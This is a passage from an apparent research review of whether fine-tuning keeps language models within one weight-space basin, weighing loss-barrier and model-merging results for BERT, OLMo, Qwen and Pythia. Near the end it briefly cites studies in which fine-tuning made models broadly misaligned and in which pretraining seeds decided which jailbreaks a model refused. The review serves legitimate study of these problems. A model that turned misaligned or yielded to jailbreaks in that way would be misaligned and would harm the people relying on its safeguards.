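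The five tasks were to judge whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI), whether one sentence implies another (RTE), whether two sentences are paraphrases (MRPC), whether a film review is positive (SST-2) and whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA). The table shows test accuracy after fine-tuning.

| Task | 20,000 steps | 200,000 steps | 2 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI | 84% | 89% | 91% |
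| RTE | 64% | 64% | 66% |
| MRPC | 77% | 83% | 85% |
| SST-2 | 88% | 91% | 92% |
| CoLA | 72% | 77% | 84% |

Longer pretraining gave the best accuracy on every task but did not consistently make fine-tuning more stable. On QNLI and RTE, the copies fine-tuned from the last checkpoint had the largest barriers. Perturbations made earlier in fine-tuning led to larger barriers at every checkpoint.

The researchers suggest that the last checkpoint may have overfitted its pretraining data and become brittle. They point to its lower accuracy before fine-tuning, which was 44 percent on QNLI and 47 percent on RTE, compared with 52 to 54 percent for the earlier checkpoints. These figures are weak support because both tasks have two labels, so all the models were close to guessing, as expected before fine-tuning.

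The same study fine-tuned OLMo, a language model with about one billion weights, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The researchers started from checkpoints that had seen 4 billion, 1.5 trillion and 3 trillion tokens, and trained each for 5,000 steps. Later checkpoints again tended to give larger barriers. Unlike in most of the BERT experiments, the barriers were also larger when the fine-tuned copies were further apart.

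Image models gave mixed results. For ResNet-50, longer pretraining made fine-tuning more stable, as Kirk would predict. But a Vision Transformer with an extra stage of training on ImageNet had barriers about ten times as large as those of a model of the same size without it.

These experiments contradict the premise as a general rule about connectivity. They are weaker evidence about mechanisms, because the researchers did not test how the copies behaved on unfamiliar inputs. For MultiBERT, however, larger barriers on QNLI and MRPC coincided with larger differences in internal representation, so the barriers probably reflect more than a different ordering of neurons.

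A commenter on the post asked whether enough pretraining could prevent fine-tuning from ever leaving a basin. Kirk replied that this could happen only with small learning rates, since a large enough rate can undo pretraining altogether.

### How far large models are from convergence

Kirk's final premise describes the models of the time, and Kirk allows for exceptions. Chinchilla and LLaMA, smaller models trained on more data, may fine-tune more consistently than GPT-3 or PaLM, the post suggests. A single pass through the data can also be a long training run. The final OLMo checkpoint was trained on 3 trillion tokens, or between 2,000 and 3,000 per weight.

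Extrapolating to the largest models also assumes that size itself has no effect. Among BERT models, the smallest produced disconnected classifiers and the largest produced connected ones. If that trend continued, greater size could offset the effect of less complete pretraining.

### Fine-tuning runs with billions of weights

Few researchers have measured barriers between fine-tuning runs at this scale. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune only the attention layers of Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, on solutions to mathematics problems. Runs with two different seeds changed the weights in very different directions, with a cosine similarity between 0.07 and 0.36 depending on the learning rate. Yet the loss halfway between the two fine-tuned models was only 0.004 higher.

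This is evidence against Kirk's conclusion, at least on connectivity, but the case is an easy one because LoRA limits how far a run can change a model, and small changes are less likely to take two copies into separate basins. The researchers tested the connection on mathematics problems like those used in training, so the result does not show how the two models would generalize.

Nikolich and colleagues also compared training methods and found no barrier between ordinary supervised fine-tuning and an offline version of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same problem. They reported a barrier with DPO, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. But the loss on that path rose from 3.82 to 7.06 and then to 8.64, the DPO model's own loss, so these figures do not show a peak between the two models. The loss also measured how well each model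 predicted the bare answer immediately after the question, whereas the DPO model wrote longer solutions before answering and solved more problems than the others.

For online GRPO, where the model learns from answers it generates during training, they compared the weight changes and the accuracy but did not report a barrier. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that weights move in a nearly straight line during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. For more than 70 percent of the weights, a straight line explained over 70 percent of the variation during training. This describes the path of a single run, so two runs could each move in a straight line and still end with a barrier between them.

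More extensive training can take a model much further from its starting point. Wang compared Qwen2.5 base models with versions that had continued pretraining on code or mathematics. The similarity between their weights was 0.5 to 0.8, compared with over 0.99 for ordinary instruction-following versions, and the loss rose by 6.7 to 7.8 nats along the path from the specialized model to the base model. However, Wang interpolated only the transformer's main blocks, so part of the rise may come from combining the base model's blocks with the specialized model's input and output layers.

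Behaviour can be consistent even when researchers try to vary it. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) studies models that become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on a narrow task. The researchers changed the learning schedule of one such task to look for other solutions, but found no strong run that was better aligned at a similar or lower training loss. This is direct evidence about behaviour, though a limited search could easily miss a rare alternative.

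### Separately pretrained models

Barriers between separately pretrained language models are large before alignment. Speck and Shepard's barriers averaged 4.93 nats across 28 pairs of GPT-2 models that differed only in seed. The learned matching of Theus and colleagues left a barrier of 0.41 between small GPT-2 models. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) extended this method to larger models. The extended version also adjusts the matrices inside each attention head and transforms both models instead of one. The table shows barriers in loss on Wikipedia text.

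| Pair of models | Weights | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 160 million | 6.28 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 410 million | 4.99 | 0.37 |
| Pythia | 1 billion | 4.60 | 0.23 |
| Pythia | 6.9 billion | 3.74 | 0.18 |
| Models trained on FineWeb-Edu and the Pile | 1.8 billion | 7.50 | 0.55 |
| OLMo | 7 billion | 8.10 | 1.53 |

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of random seeds. One Pythia model in each pair trained on the original data and the other on a version without duplicates, while the 1.8-billion-weight models trained on different collections of text. Different data should make the models harder to connect, so the low barriers are more impressive.

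But the barriers after alignment probably understate the rise in loss. Li and Shen trained the alignment on Wikipedia text, which could not change what the endpoints compute but could fit the mixtures to that text. For the largest Pythia pair, perplexity was about 13 at both ends, 9.7 one-tenth of the way along the line, and 15.7 at the midpoint. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the loss rises by 0.48 nats from the one-tenth point to the midpoint, well above the reported barrier of 0.18.

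Weight matching, which does not use the loss, lowered the barrier for the 160-million-weight Pythia models only from 6.28 to 6.04 and slightly raised it for the pairs with 410 million and 1 billion weights. In the earlier experiments on small GPT-2 models, it had removed more than half of the barrier. The low barriers at larger scale therefore depend on a flexible search that trains on the loss, which makes them weaker evidence of shared internal structure.

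The merged models also performed much worse than the originals. On SciQ, a science test, the original Pythia model with one billion weights answered 83.9 percent of the questions correctly, and the aligned average answered 64.4 percent. On the easier part of ARC, another science test, the scores were 56.7 and 37.2 percent. Li and Shen acknowledge that a low barrier on Wikipedia text does not ensure good performance on other tasks, and suggest that training the alignment on more data might help.

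Comparisons of behaviour are more informative here than loss barriers. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found that the pretraining seed affected which adversarial prompts a one-billion-weight model refused much more than the seed for later safety training did. Kirk's argument covers only the variation that fine-tuning adds to a given pretrained model, so it leaves out pretraining, which may be the larger source of path dependence.
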